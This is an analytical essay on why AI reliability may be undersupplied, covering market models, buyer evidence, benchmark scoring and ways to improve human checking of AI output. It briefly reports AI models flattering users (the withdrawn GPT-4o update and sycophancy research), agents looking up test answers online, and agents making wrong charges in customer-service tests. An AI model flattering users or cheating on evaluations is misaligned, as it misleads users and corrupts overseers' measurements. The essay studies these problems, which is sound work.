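Banning companies from selling several versions might not help. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, a ban usually lowers the quality of the best version further, though more people get it. Competition also lowers the best quality, but it can raise the worst, because rival companies drive down the price of any quality level that at least two of them can supply. Tolerant users may then get a decent product for free.

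Some companies will still prefer to sell one version. In *When Are Single-Contract Menus Profit-Maximizing?*, Sandmann (2023) finds that selling one version is most profitable if the net benefit of extra quality shrinks faster for keener buyers. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, companies sell one version when buyers have similar enough tastes or when the cost of improving the top version rises quickly.

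### Is AI pooled or segmented?

AI companies offer free plans, paid plans and models at several prices, and other companies build specialist products on those models. This range looks much more like a menu than Iyidogan and Ozkes's single contract. A law firm can buy a tool that looks up citations in a legal database, and a hospital can buy a system tested on patients like its own.

But many of these products share the same underlying model. Training a model to make fewer mistakes is mostly a one-time cost, while checking an answer against a database, running the model several times or asking a person to review the result adds a cost to every answer. Companies can easily sell different amounts of these per-answer checks to different customers. The underlying model is closer to a pooled product, so users' tolerance of errors probably affects the model more than it affects the checks that specialist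 companies add.

Customers on paid plans may also be paying for speed, higher usage limits or the ability to do harder tasks, rather than for reliability. A price list with four plans segments the market for reliability only if the expensive plans make fewer mistakes on the work their buyers do. All the models above measure quality with a single number, so they can't show what happens when customers pay for a more capable AI that is no more reliable.

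Companies sell AI plans to people or employers, but stakes vary from task to task. Even if companies offer different plans to different customers, each subscription still covers both minor and important tasks. An office worker may use the same subscription to summarize a supplier report in the morning and a contract in the afternoon. If 95% of her tasks are minor, her employer may choose a plan that suits those tasks, and the contract then gets the same reliability.

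The pooled model therefore describes the whole AI market poorly, but it fits parts of it. People who use AI to plan holidays have little influence on the reliability of a tested system that a bank buys for one purpose, but they still affect that of a general chatbot that a small firm uses for everything.

### When buyers can't see reliability

A choice of products protects demanding users only if they can tell which one is more reliable. If they can't, they may pay for the better version and get the worse one, or refuse to pay extra for reliability they can't confirm.

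*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes this problem in the used-car market. Sellers know whether their cars are good and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars won't accept a price that reflects the average car, so they keep their cars. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of fairly good cars withdraw too.

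In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, less than the price. Lowering the price to 0.8 doesn't help, because the average quality falls to 0.4, which is worth 0.6. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

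Unlike car owners, AI companies can choose how good their product is, so hidden quality affects how much effort they put into it as well as which products get sold. Suppose two companies sell contract-review tools, one with a 1% error rate and one with 3%, and buyers can't tell them apart. The more careful company has higher costs but can't charge more. Akerlof argues that the reward for good quality then goes mainly to sellers as a group, by improving their average reputation, rather than to the seller who paid for it.

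A buyer would have to check about 770 outputs from each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1% and 3% with a standard statistical test. A hospital group might do that, but an individual lawyer won't. A demanding buyer who can't detect the difference gives the careful company no more incentive than a tolerant buyer who doesn't mind it.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and professional licensing as ways markets deal with this problem. Dissatisfied customers can retaliate against a brand by refusing to buy anything that carries its name. This could discourage an AI company from neglecting reliability if it uses one brand for its free chatbot and its business products, since an embarrassing error in the chatbot may put off a bank. The fear of losing customers in Iyidogan and Ozkes's model rests on the same idea. *Product Quality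 with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) traces it to a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler, in which sellers maintain quality because they expect future prices to exceed their costs.

Retaliation requires customers to notice errors, and Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that they notice every one. This assumption is far too favorable to the market, because people who don't check AI output often miss its mistakes. In the example with 25% demanding users, the seller spends 0.25 per answer on checking and needs another 0.25 in profit to make honest checking worthwhile. If customers noticed only half the errors, the profit needed would rise to about 0.36. If they noticed one in ten, it would be about 1.19, and the price would exceed what even a perfect answer is worth to a tolerant user, so sellers would reduce their checking instead.

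The model is also favorable to the market because its tolerant users leave after one mistake, just as demanding users do, even though they lose little from it. Real tolerant users may stay with a company after several mistakes, which would give it even less incentive to be reliable.

Users who check the AI's answers help those who don't. If a company treats all its customers alike and enough of them notice errors and leave, it has to keep errors down for everyone. Less checking could weaken this pressure even if nobody became more willing to accept mistakes.

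### When the buyer does not bear the loss

AI's errors often hurt people other than the buyer, such as the jobseekers affected by the system that Deloitte's report was meant to review. The discussion so far has assumed that the buyer bears the losses. When someone else does, the buyer may look tolerant simply for that reason.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that companies will put too much unchecked AI to work because they keep the savings from not checking it, while much of the risk falls on others. Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide claims, and 1% of the decisions are wrong. Each error costs a customer $300 but costs the insurer only $50 in complaints and corrections. Checking a decision costs $1 and catches every error. On average, a check prevents $3.50 in losses, but only 50 cents of that would have fallen on the insurer. The insurer therefore skips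 the checks, and it has no reason to pay an AI company much for fewer errors either.

In this model, a company automates a task when AI costs less than a person's wage. Whether it can afford to check the result depends on the checker's wage, how long errors take to show up, and how experienced the checkers are. Doubling the time it takes for errors to appear doubles the cost of checking, and doubling the checkers' experience halves it. Checking pension advice costs more than finding a bug that crashes a program immediately, because bad advice may look fine for twenty years.

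Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and Catalini and colleagues expect such tasks to become more common. Computing power keeps making automation cheaper, while checking depends on people's time and experience. Automation may also reduce that experience, because junior staff learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work. Suppose routine work provides 80% of the practice that keeps checkers skilled, AI takes over half of that work, and people get no other practice to replace it. In the researchers' equations, experience eventually falls by 40% and checking becomes about two thirds more expensive.

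These predictions depend on people continuing to do most of the checking. In programming and mathematics, automatic tests and computer-checked proofs can find some errors quickly and with little effort, and Catalini and colleagues accept that faster feedback would let people check more. Their argument is more convincing for advice, management and medicine, where no equivalent test exists.

Their point about who bears the loss doesn't depend on any of these predictions, because it holds even for a company with plenty of skilled checkers. Liability rules can change how much of the loss a company bears.

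### Why companies might improve reliability anyway

Users' tolerance for errors doesn't matter much if reliability improves as a side effect of something else that customers want. A company that trains a model to solve harder problems may also make it better at easy ones. Users who wanted the new abilities would then also get summaries with fewer errors, even if they hadn't asked for greater accuracy.

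AI models have probably become a good deal more reliable since 2023 as they have improved, but newer models are not always more reliable. In the legal drafting test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than an older model. Companies also choose whether to use a better model to make familiar tasks more dependable or to offer new tasks that it only sometimes gets right. Customers can see a new task in a demonstration more easily than they can see that a familiar one has become more dependable.

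Long tasks give companies a more direct reason to reduce errors. An AI agent that books a trip or rewrites a program has to get many steps right in a row. If its errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, its chance of success falls quickly as the number of steps grows:

| Number of steps | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
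| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Someone who asks single questions would barely notice the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy. But on a 100-step task, an agent that is 99% accurate at each step would fail nearly two times in three, while one that is 99.9% accurate would fail about one time in ten. A company that wants to sell agents for long tasks must therefore reduce errors further than chatbot users would ever have demanded. If both products use the same model, chatbot users benefit too.

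Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly. They can notice some of their own mistakes and try again. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but repairs nine out of ten of its errors does as well over 100 steps as one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Errors also cluster, since an agent that misunderstands the task at the start may get most of the later steps wrong. If the same number of errors falls on fewer tasks, more tasks succeed.

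Long tasks also put more pressure on companies to fix some errors than others. Customers can tell that an agent has failed when its program won't run or the trip it booked has no return flight. But an agent that takes 100 steps to write a market report can copy a wrong figure at step 12 and still produce fluent text. The customer sees a completed task, so the company loses no sale. To sell long tasks, a company has to fix the errors that stop an agent from finishing, but it can leave many that only a careful reader would find.

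## What do buyers demand, and what reliability do they get?

If people pay less for an AI after seeing it make mistakes, companies have a reason to reduce errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do pay less, using real money, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

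Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and earned $0.50 if it drew the diagram they wanted. After each bid, the computer drew a random price, which participants paid if they had bid at least that much. Bids didn't affect the price, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what an attempt seemed worth.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors reduced bids by much less than they reduced the tool's apparent value. If the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, an attempt would be worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents, compared with about 6 cents for bids. This weak reaction was partly reasonable, because ten attempts are a small sample and success also depended on how well participants described the diagram. But if buyers in general react this weakly, a company that reduces its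 errors can charge for only part of the benefit.

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to be more surprising, and so to put people off more, than errors on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 for errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 for errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Difficulty may still matter, because the data are also compatible with a gap of 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of going from one error to three. In a follow-up analysis, five errors on easy diagrams lowered bids more than five on hard ones among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI.

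Participants in the experiment saw every error and then a summary of the error rate, whereas people who use AI at work miss many of its errors and can't hold those against it. The experiment may therefore overstate how much errors matter to buyers. But it may also understate this, because participants had no rival tool to choose. If a better tool cost the same, a difference that takes 3 cents off a bid might be enough to make a buyer switch.

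Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking its output. But people can have this concern and still keep paying for the product.

### What organizations do when they deploy agents

Organizations often have more to lose from errors than people drawing diagrams do. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents and surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or on trial (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). In the survey, 38% gave top priority to core technical performance, a category that covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle growth. Another 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. They conclude that reliability is the main obstacle. The interviews are better evidence for this than the 38%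 figure, which covers more than reliability.

The teams dealt with unreliable models mainly by limiting what their agents could do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had their agents follow a predefined sequence of tasks. One agent investigates faults in a live system and reports them to engineers, but can't change the system. About half of the surveyed agents served the organization's own employees, so mistakes did less harm and colleagues could catch them.

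Most teams also relied on people to judge the output. Of the 31 respondents who said how they evaluate their agents, 74% used human reviewers and 52% used another AI model. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers and used user feedback and comparisons between versions instead. Good tests can be hard to build. One team, whose agent handles insurance approvals, learns about some errors only when they cause financial losses or delay a patient's approval.

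These organizations want reliable results, but they get much of that reliability from their own engineers and reviewers rather than from the model's supplier. This reduces the pressure on the supplier to make the model more reliable, but doesn't remove it. An agent that has to stop after five steps uses the model less than one that works all day, so a supplier whose model needs less supervision can sell more of it.

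The sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts. It also leaves out teams that gave up on agents, some of them perhaps because of errors, so it may understate the problem. Models have improved a lot since 2025, and the limit on steps has probably loosened.

Thinner evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and found that companies let agents do less than the agents are capable of. They attribute this to a lack of information about the agents and of a way to qualify them for use. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) reports that hallucinations and errors affected users' confidence, so teams increasingly started agents on simple tasks and gave them more autonomy in stages.

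*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) reports a Dynatrace survey which found that people verify 69% of AI agents' decisions and that about half of agent projects in large companies are still trials. Dynatrace sells software for monitoring computer systems, so it benefits if companies think agents need watching. The 69% figure doesn't show how thorough the verification is.

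### Can buyers ask for reliability?

A buyer who wants to write reliability into a contract needs a way to define and measure it. Even among banks, which have money, technical staff and a lot to lose, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) finds no common form for stating or testing the limits on what an agent may do. Each organization deploying an agent sets its own. The same paper reports that banks are using AI anyway. The American bank BNY has more than 125 AI applications in use, and about 1,500 employees of the Singaporean bank DBS work with agents that draft credit assessments.

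Published tests often leave out what these buyers need to know. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) cites a review of 84 evaluations of AI agents, which found that researchers measure capability extensively but seldom measure trust or how agents perform over time.

Two agents with similar success rates can also need different amounts of supervision. *READY or Not* (2026) compared agents that had nearly the same success rate when working alone. To meet a target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one agent's work but only 29.6% of the other's. Over 10,000 tasks, that is 960 extra reviews, which a buyer could not predict from the success rates alone.

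### Do buyers pay for better models?

Data on prices and usage are better evidence of demand than what buyers say they want, because the data record what buyers choose. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers businesses and developers who pay for AI models by the token, a small piece of text. Its data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's cloud service. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon.

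More capable models cost more. On an index that combines eight tests of ability, each extra point was associated with a price about 3.9% higher, and ten points with a price nearly 50% higher. As the price of any given level of ability fell steeply, buyers moved to better models. The median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price they paid per token stayed roughly the same.

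Most buyers still didn't choose the best model, apparently because a cheaper one was good enough for many uses. In December 2025, the top model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less.

Buyers do not seem to pay more for higher-stakes work. In late 2025, people working on search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank highly in search results) paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens. The average for legal work was $0.16, the lowest mentioned, just below translation at $0.17. The paper counts search engine optimization among its "high-stakes domains", though few people would rank its stakes above those of law.

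This doesn't show that lawyers care little about errors. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at startups, while law firms may buy specialist products that don't appear in these data. Some of the legal work may be sorting large numbers of documents, which a cheap model can do well enough. A firm can also use a cheap model and still spend a lot on lawyers to check its output.

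Buyers pay a premium for closed models, which only their maker and its partners can supply, and this is a better sign that they value something beyond test scores. Open models, which anyone with suitable computers can run, cost about 87% less at the same level of measured ability, yet closed models still handled about three quarters of the tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that buyers may see differences in ability that the index misses, or may care about brand, privacy and customer support. Reliability could account for part of the premium, but nobody has measured how much.

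The paper's estimate of price sensitivity is of limited help in judging what buyers would pay for fewer errors, because it compares companies selling the same open model, where quality is nearly equal. When one of these companies cuts its price by 10%, use of its service rises by about 11%. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, had a related problem when estimating how buyers substitute between models, because the posted prices of individual models barely changed.

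Buyers switch models quickly. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point between those months. But a lot of the switching was between versions from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models hardly changed.

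Businesses on Microsoft's service also tended to settle on one model. In mid-2025, about half of them used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest gave one model more than 90% of their usage. A company can therefore keep many of its customers by releasing a better model every few months. These data don't show whether "better" has to include fewer errors, because they don't record why anyone switched.

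### How reliable are the models?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents. The tests included 165 tasks that involved web browsing and working with files, and 26 that simulated customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made some of the agents' tools fail. They conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

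The scores in the Princeton group's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* seem to support this. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of the contrast comes from the scale, because even weak agents score highly for coping with faults, which leaves them less room to improve. The most reliable agent is less than half as far from a perfect score as the least reliable one (0.13 against 0.31).

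The reliability score also deliberately excludes accuracy, so an agent that rarely succeeds can still score fairly high. A user who gets 20 wrong results in every hundred instead of 50 is better off, even if the errors are just as hard to predict. If reliability means giving correct output consistently, it has improved considerably, and these results don't show that companies have neglected it.

An agent's failures are still hard to anticipate. The best score for consistent outcomes is 0.87. Under the scoring formula, a task scores 0.36 if one of its five runs turns out differently from the others, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The agent with the best score must therefore have had mixed results on between 14% and 20% of tasks. Someone who saw it succeed once at one of those tasks could not count on it succeeding the next time.

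An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which results need checking. The researchers asked each agent how confident it was after every task, then calculated how often a successful task had received a higher rating than a failed one. Random ratings would score 0.5. The highest score was 0.75, and the agent with the highest task accuracy scored 0.54. In recent models, average confidence is closer to the actual success rate. But if an agent succeeds 80% of the time and says it is 80% sure of every result, its ratings don't help the user find the 20% that failed.

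Progress has been uneven. Recent models break fewer rules in the customer service tasks, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues think that the gains in safety and average confidence come from deliberate effort, and that consistency has improved little because companies have not aimed for it. That is plausible, but consistency may also be harder to improve. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to attempt a task.

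On the browsing tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models have since overtaken both. The tests are narrow, with one setup for each set of tasks. The researchers had to fix several problems before publishing their final results, including agents that looked up the answers online.

Rabanser and colleagues also explain why imperfect agents sell so well. A coding assistant that succeeds 90% of the time can be worth having if a programmer reviews its code before using it, but the same agent would be unacceptable without that review. The review only helps if the programmer catches the errors, which the studies of routine approval give reason to doubt.

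Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has more recent results from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual questions from several fields. On the main score, models gain points for correct answers, lose points for wrong ones and get zero for declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%.

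If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got no more than 68% right, so it got at most 14% wrong. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. These figures don't measure error rates in everyday work, where the questions are often easier and a model can usually look things up.

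### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of AI models give no credit for declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep making things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and a version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

The argument has two parts. The first is that learning to predict text, which is how a language model's training begins, is enough to produce some false statements. If nothing in the training text lets the model tell a true statement from a plausible false one, it will sometimes produce the false one. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

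Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but tests that count only correct answers discourage this. Suppose two models know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. One always guesses, and the other declines when it is unsure:

| | Always guesses | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0 |
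| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy score | 70% | 60% |
| Right minus wrong | 40 | 60 |

The model that makes 30 false statements ranks above the one that makes none on accuracy, but below it when wrong answers are subtracted. More generally, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, when it is more than 90% sure.

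Accuracy scores encourage more guessing than is good for even tolerant users. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model of the AI market, a tolerant user gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1.5 from a wrong one. If "I don't know" is worth nothing to that user, an answer is worth having only when it is more than 60% likely to be right. For a demanding user, who gains 3 from a right answer and loses 10 from a wrong one, the threshold is about 77%. Under accuracy scoring the threshold is zero, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Companies that aim for high accuracy scores may therefore supply more errors than any of their customers want, even if no one has lowered their standards.

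Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main tests are scored, because they think more hallucination tests won't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Their arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from scoring. OpenAI could also train its models to decline to answer more often, even if that lowers their scores. It has less reason to do so if buyers choose models by those scores, so the argument is partly about what buyers look at. AA-Omniscience is at least one well-known ranking in which guessing can lower a company's position.

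Users' ratings can also reward agreement and flattery over correctness. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company said users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Many users complained once everyone had it, so demand also worked against flattery after it became obvious, but a wrong answer in a pleasant tone is harder to notice.

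### The precedent of software security

Buyers of commercial software have long put up with defects. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, explained in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) why this market supplied too little security. It made sense for software companies to ship first and fix problems in later versions, because a program with many users attracts more users, and customers find it hard to leave. Buyers wouldn't pay extra for security because they couldn't tell secure products from insecure ones, the same problem Akerlof described in the market for used cars.

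Anderson also stressed that the losses often fell on someone else. People might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer from viruses, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against another company's website.

Microsoft changed its practices after attacks made obvious the harm insecure software could do. In July 2001, a self-spreading program called Code Red infected more than 350,000 computers running Microsoft's web server software in less than a day. Another, Nimda, followed in September, and the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look into alternatives to the server software. In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The company interrupted work on Windows for about two months to train developers and search for flaws.

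The results took years to appear. Two more programs of this kind, Slammer and Blaster, spread through Microsoft software in 2003, and the Windows XP update that turned on an improved firewall by default came only in 2004. The attacks were probably not the only reason for the change, since Microsoft also faced growing competition from free software such as Linux.

The AI market shares several features Anderson described. Companies race to release new abilities, buyers struggle to measure reliability, and errors often harm people who didn't choose the product. The comparison is very close for attacks on AI agents, because agents are software and attackers look for their weaknesses.

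It is weaker for ordinary mistakes. Attackers turn hidden flaws into visible disasters, as when Code Red struck hundreds of thousands of computers within hours. Nobody has a similar motive to expose a wrong figure in a supplier report. Such errors are scattered across millions of documents, and each may cost little. Their total cost could exceed that of a major attack without causing the kind of crisis that changed Microsoft's priorities. Courts are an exception, because opposing lawyers have a motive to look for errors.

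AI errors are also harder to repair than bugs in ordinary software. A programmer can usually fix a bug and test the fix, but retraining a model to avoid one kind of mistake may change its behavior elsewhere. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept running old models because newer ones broke their agents.

The main reason to expect AI companies to respond sooner than software companies did is that their customers can switch more easily. A business that wanted to leave Windows in 2001 would have had to replace its programs and retrain its staff, whereas a developer on OpenRouter can change models in minutes. But a developer who switches to get fewer errors has to know which model makes fewer on their own work, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of test tasks for finding out.

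## What can raise checking or reliability when users do not ask for it?

Users who tolerate errors have little reason to check AI output or pay for a more reliable system, but others can give them one. Employers and software designers can make checking easier, better targeted or better paid. Courts, insurers and large buyers can make errors expensive for the companies that cause them.

### Showing people where to look

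*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture in which 140 Accenture research staff had 70 hours to write two executive summaries from ChatGPT output. One group saw highlighting on correct passages, possible errors and possible omissions. A second group saw highlighting only on the possible errors and omissions, and a third saw plain text.

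People with the full highlighting found more errors and omissions but took longer. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the lighter version best balanced accuracy and time, but gives no figures for either. The three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of which errors to look for. Chakraborty sees this as overconfidence. It could equally mean that highlighting helps people find errors without teaching them anything, so the benefit would end once the highlighting was removed.

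The highlighting came from a hypothetical tool. A real one would have to find the errors itself, and readers may check unmarked text less carefully. Suppose people normally catch 40% of errors, but with highlighting they catch 90% of the marked ones and only 10% of the rest. A tool that marks 80% of errors would then raise the share they catch to 74%, while one that marks 30% would lower it to 34%.

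The benefit of marking parts of an AI's output also depends on how those parts are chosen. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study of 30 programmers, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues found that marking the pieces of AI-written code that a programmer would probably need to edit helped, while marking the pieces to which the AI had assigned a low probability brought no clear benefit.

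### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two and recheck where they differ. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so users will probably switch such a feature off if they can.

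Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is also weak protection when that answer is confident and wrong. The dermatology professionals and chess players in Liu's reanalyses all made their own judgment first, and bad advice still misled some of them.

Asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer suits short judgments, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. An office worker who had to write a supplier summary before reading the AI's version would save no time. A quicker variant would be to look up the three most important figures in the report and write them down before opening the AI's summary.

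### Paying people to work out the answer

People may follow an AI that they know is worse than they are, simply because thinking takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* sets this out in a short model. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* and a person working alone is right with probability *w*. A right answer earns *G*, a wrong one loses *B*, and working alone takes effort worth *k*. Following the AI then pays whenever

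*a* ≥ *w* − *k*/(*G* + *B*).

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses nothing, and the effort of working out an answer costs the equivalent of 1 penny. Someone who is right 70% of the time should then follow any AI that is right more than about 53% of the time. Higher stakes shrink the gap between these two percentages, as does a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves. The gap closes completely when the bonus equals the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, which here is about 1.4 pence.

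The researchers tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves. One group earned no bonus, and one earned a flat bonus on every picture. A third earned a larger bonus, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low. Participants in all three groups could earn at most £1.80.

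| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if worked out alone | 3p, plus 6p if worked out alone when the AI was unsure |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on pictures where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

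Both bonuses clearly made people accept the AI's answer less often, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. The paper reports the overall gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, a difference that could easily arise by chance with 60 people per group. The weighted test behind that result seems to treat the data as far more observations than there were people. Even the gain of about 7 points on pictures where people usually beat the AI is less certain than it appears.

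The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, fewer than the 16.3 without a bonus. An employer who cares more about avoiding errors than about speed might accept that.

Some participants collected the flat bonus by choosing to work alone and then entering the AI's answer. Among people who chose to work alone, 45% of answers matched the AI's with the flat bonus and 17% without one. Many of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants admitted copying for the money. Hiding the AI's answer until people had committed to their own would prevent this.

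Employers could pay for good results instead of for independent work, but this can be very expensive. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who is poor at checking, and whose AI succeeds 70% of the time, passes on the AI's output unchecked, which leaves the institution with a payoff of 6.2. To make that worker prefer working alone, the institution would have to pay an extra 6 for every success, and its own payoff would fall to 2.7. Paying the worker about 0.53 for each full check would get the output checked and raise the institution's payoff slightly, to 6.3. The model assumes that the institution can see how much effort goes into a check. If it can see only that a box was ticked, it may end up paying workers who tick the box without checking.

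### Planting known errors

To keep screeners alert when real weapons are rare, airport software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. An employer could do the same with AI output by altering a figure in one summary out of 50 and restoring the original figure before anyone uses the summary.

Experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) support the idea. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after these became rare again. The researchers concluded that people had missed rare targets mainly because they were less ready to report one, not because their eyesight or skill was worse. Planted errors may therefore also make reviewers reject more good output.

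Planting errors also measures *d*, the share of errors that a check catches, which surveys can't do. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 summaries containing 20 planted errors and finds 12 of them, along with 9 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 60% of them, so there were about 15 real errors and the reviewer missed about 6. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and the true share could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

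The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Changing a digit is easy, but planting a misleading emphasis or leaving out a caveat takes skill. Reviewers also spend time on invented errors and may resent being tested. If the employer forgets to remove a planted error, it stays in the work.

### Spending review time where it matters

Reviewers usually have too little time to check everything well, so an employer can reduce losses from errors by choosing what reviewers check. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for 190 routine summaries and 10 contracts, and 5% of each contain an error. An error costs $50 in a summary and $20,000 in a contract. If the reviewer spends three minutes on each document and catches 20% of errors, the expected loss is $8,380 a week. If the reviewer instead spends an hour on each contract, catches 80% of the errors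 there and ignores the summaries, the expected loss falls to $2,475.

Nobody knows in advance which summary will end up in a paper for the board. Even so, concentrating checks on the contracts in this example remains better unless about 30 of the 190 summaries turn out to have stakes as high as a contract's. An employer can also require a check when the stakes rise, for example by having whoever adds AI text to a board paper compare it with the source.

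Reviewers could also use the AI's confidence to choose what to check, as in the targeted bonus experiment. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. The image classifier in that experiment was adjusted to make its confidence more accurate, but the AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were poor at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

Users may also check each approval request more carefully when there are fewer of them. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, though partly for reasons unrelated to errors. But approving many small steps at once can let errors through, because a plan can look sensible even if one of its steps later goes wrong.

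### Letting machines check

An automated reviewer can check every output at far lower cost than a person, and boredom doesn't affect its work. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Other automated checks compare a summary with its source, look up citations in a database or run tests on code.

False alarms limit how useful such a reviewer is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the reviewer catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the good outputs. It then flags about 59 outputs, and about 50 of those are false alarms. Reading 59 outputs is much less work than reading 1,000, but a person who finds that most flags are false alarms may start dismissing them by habit.

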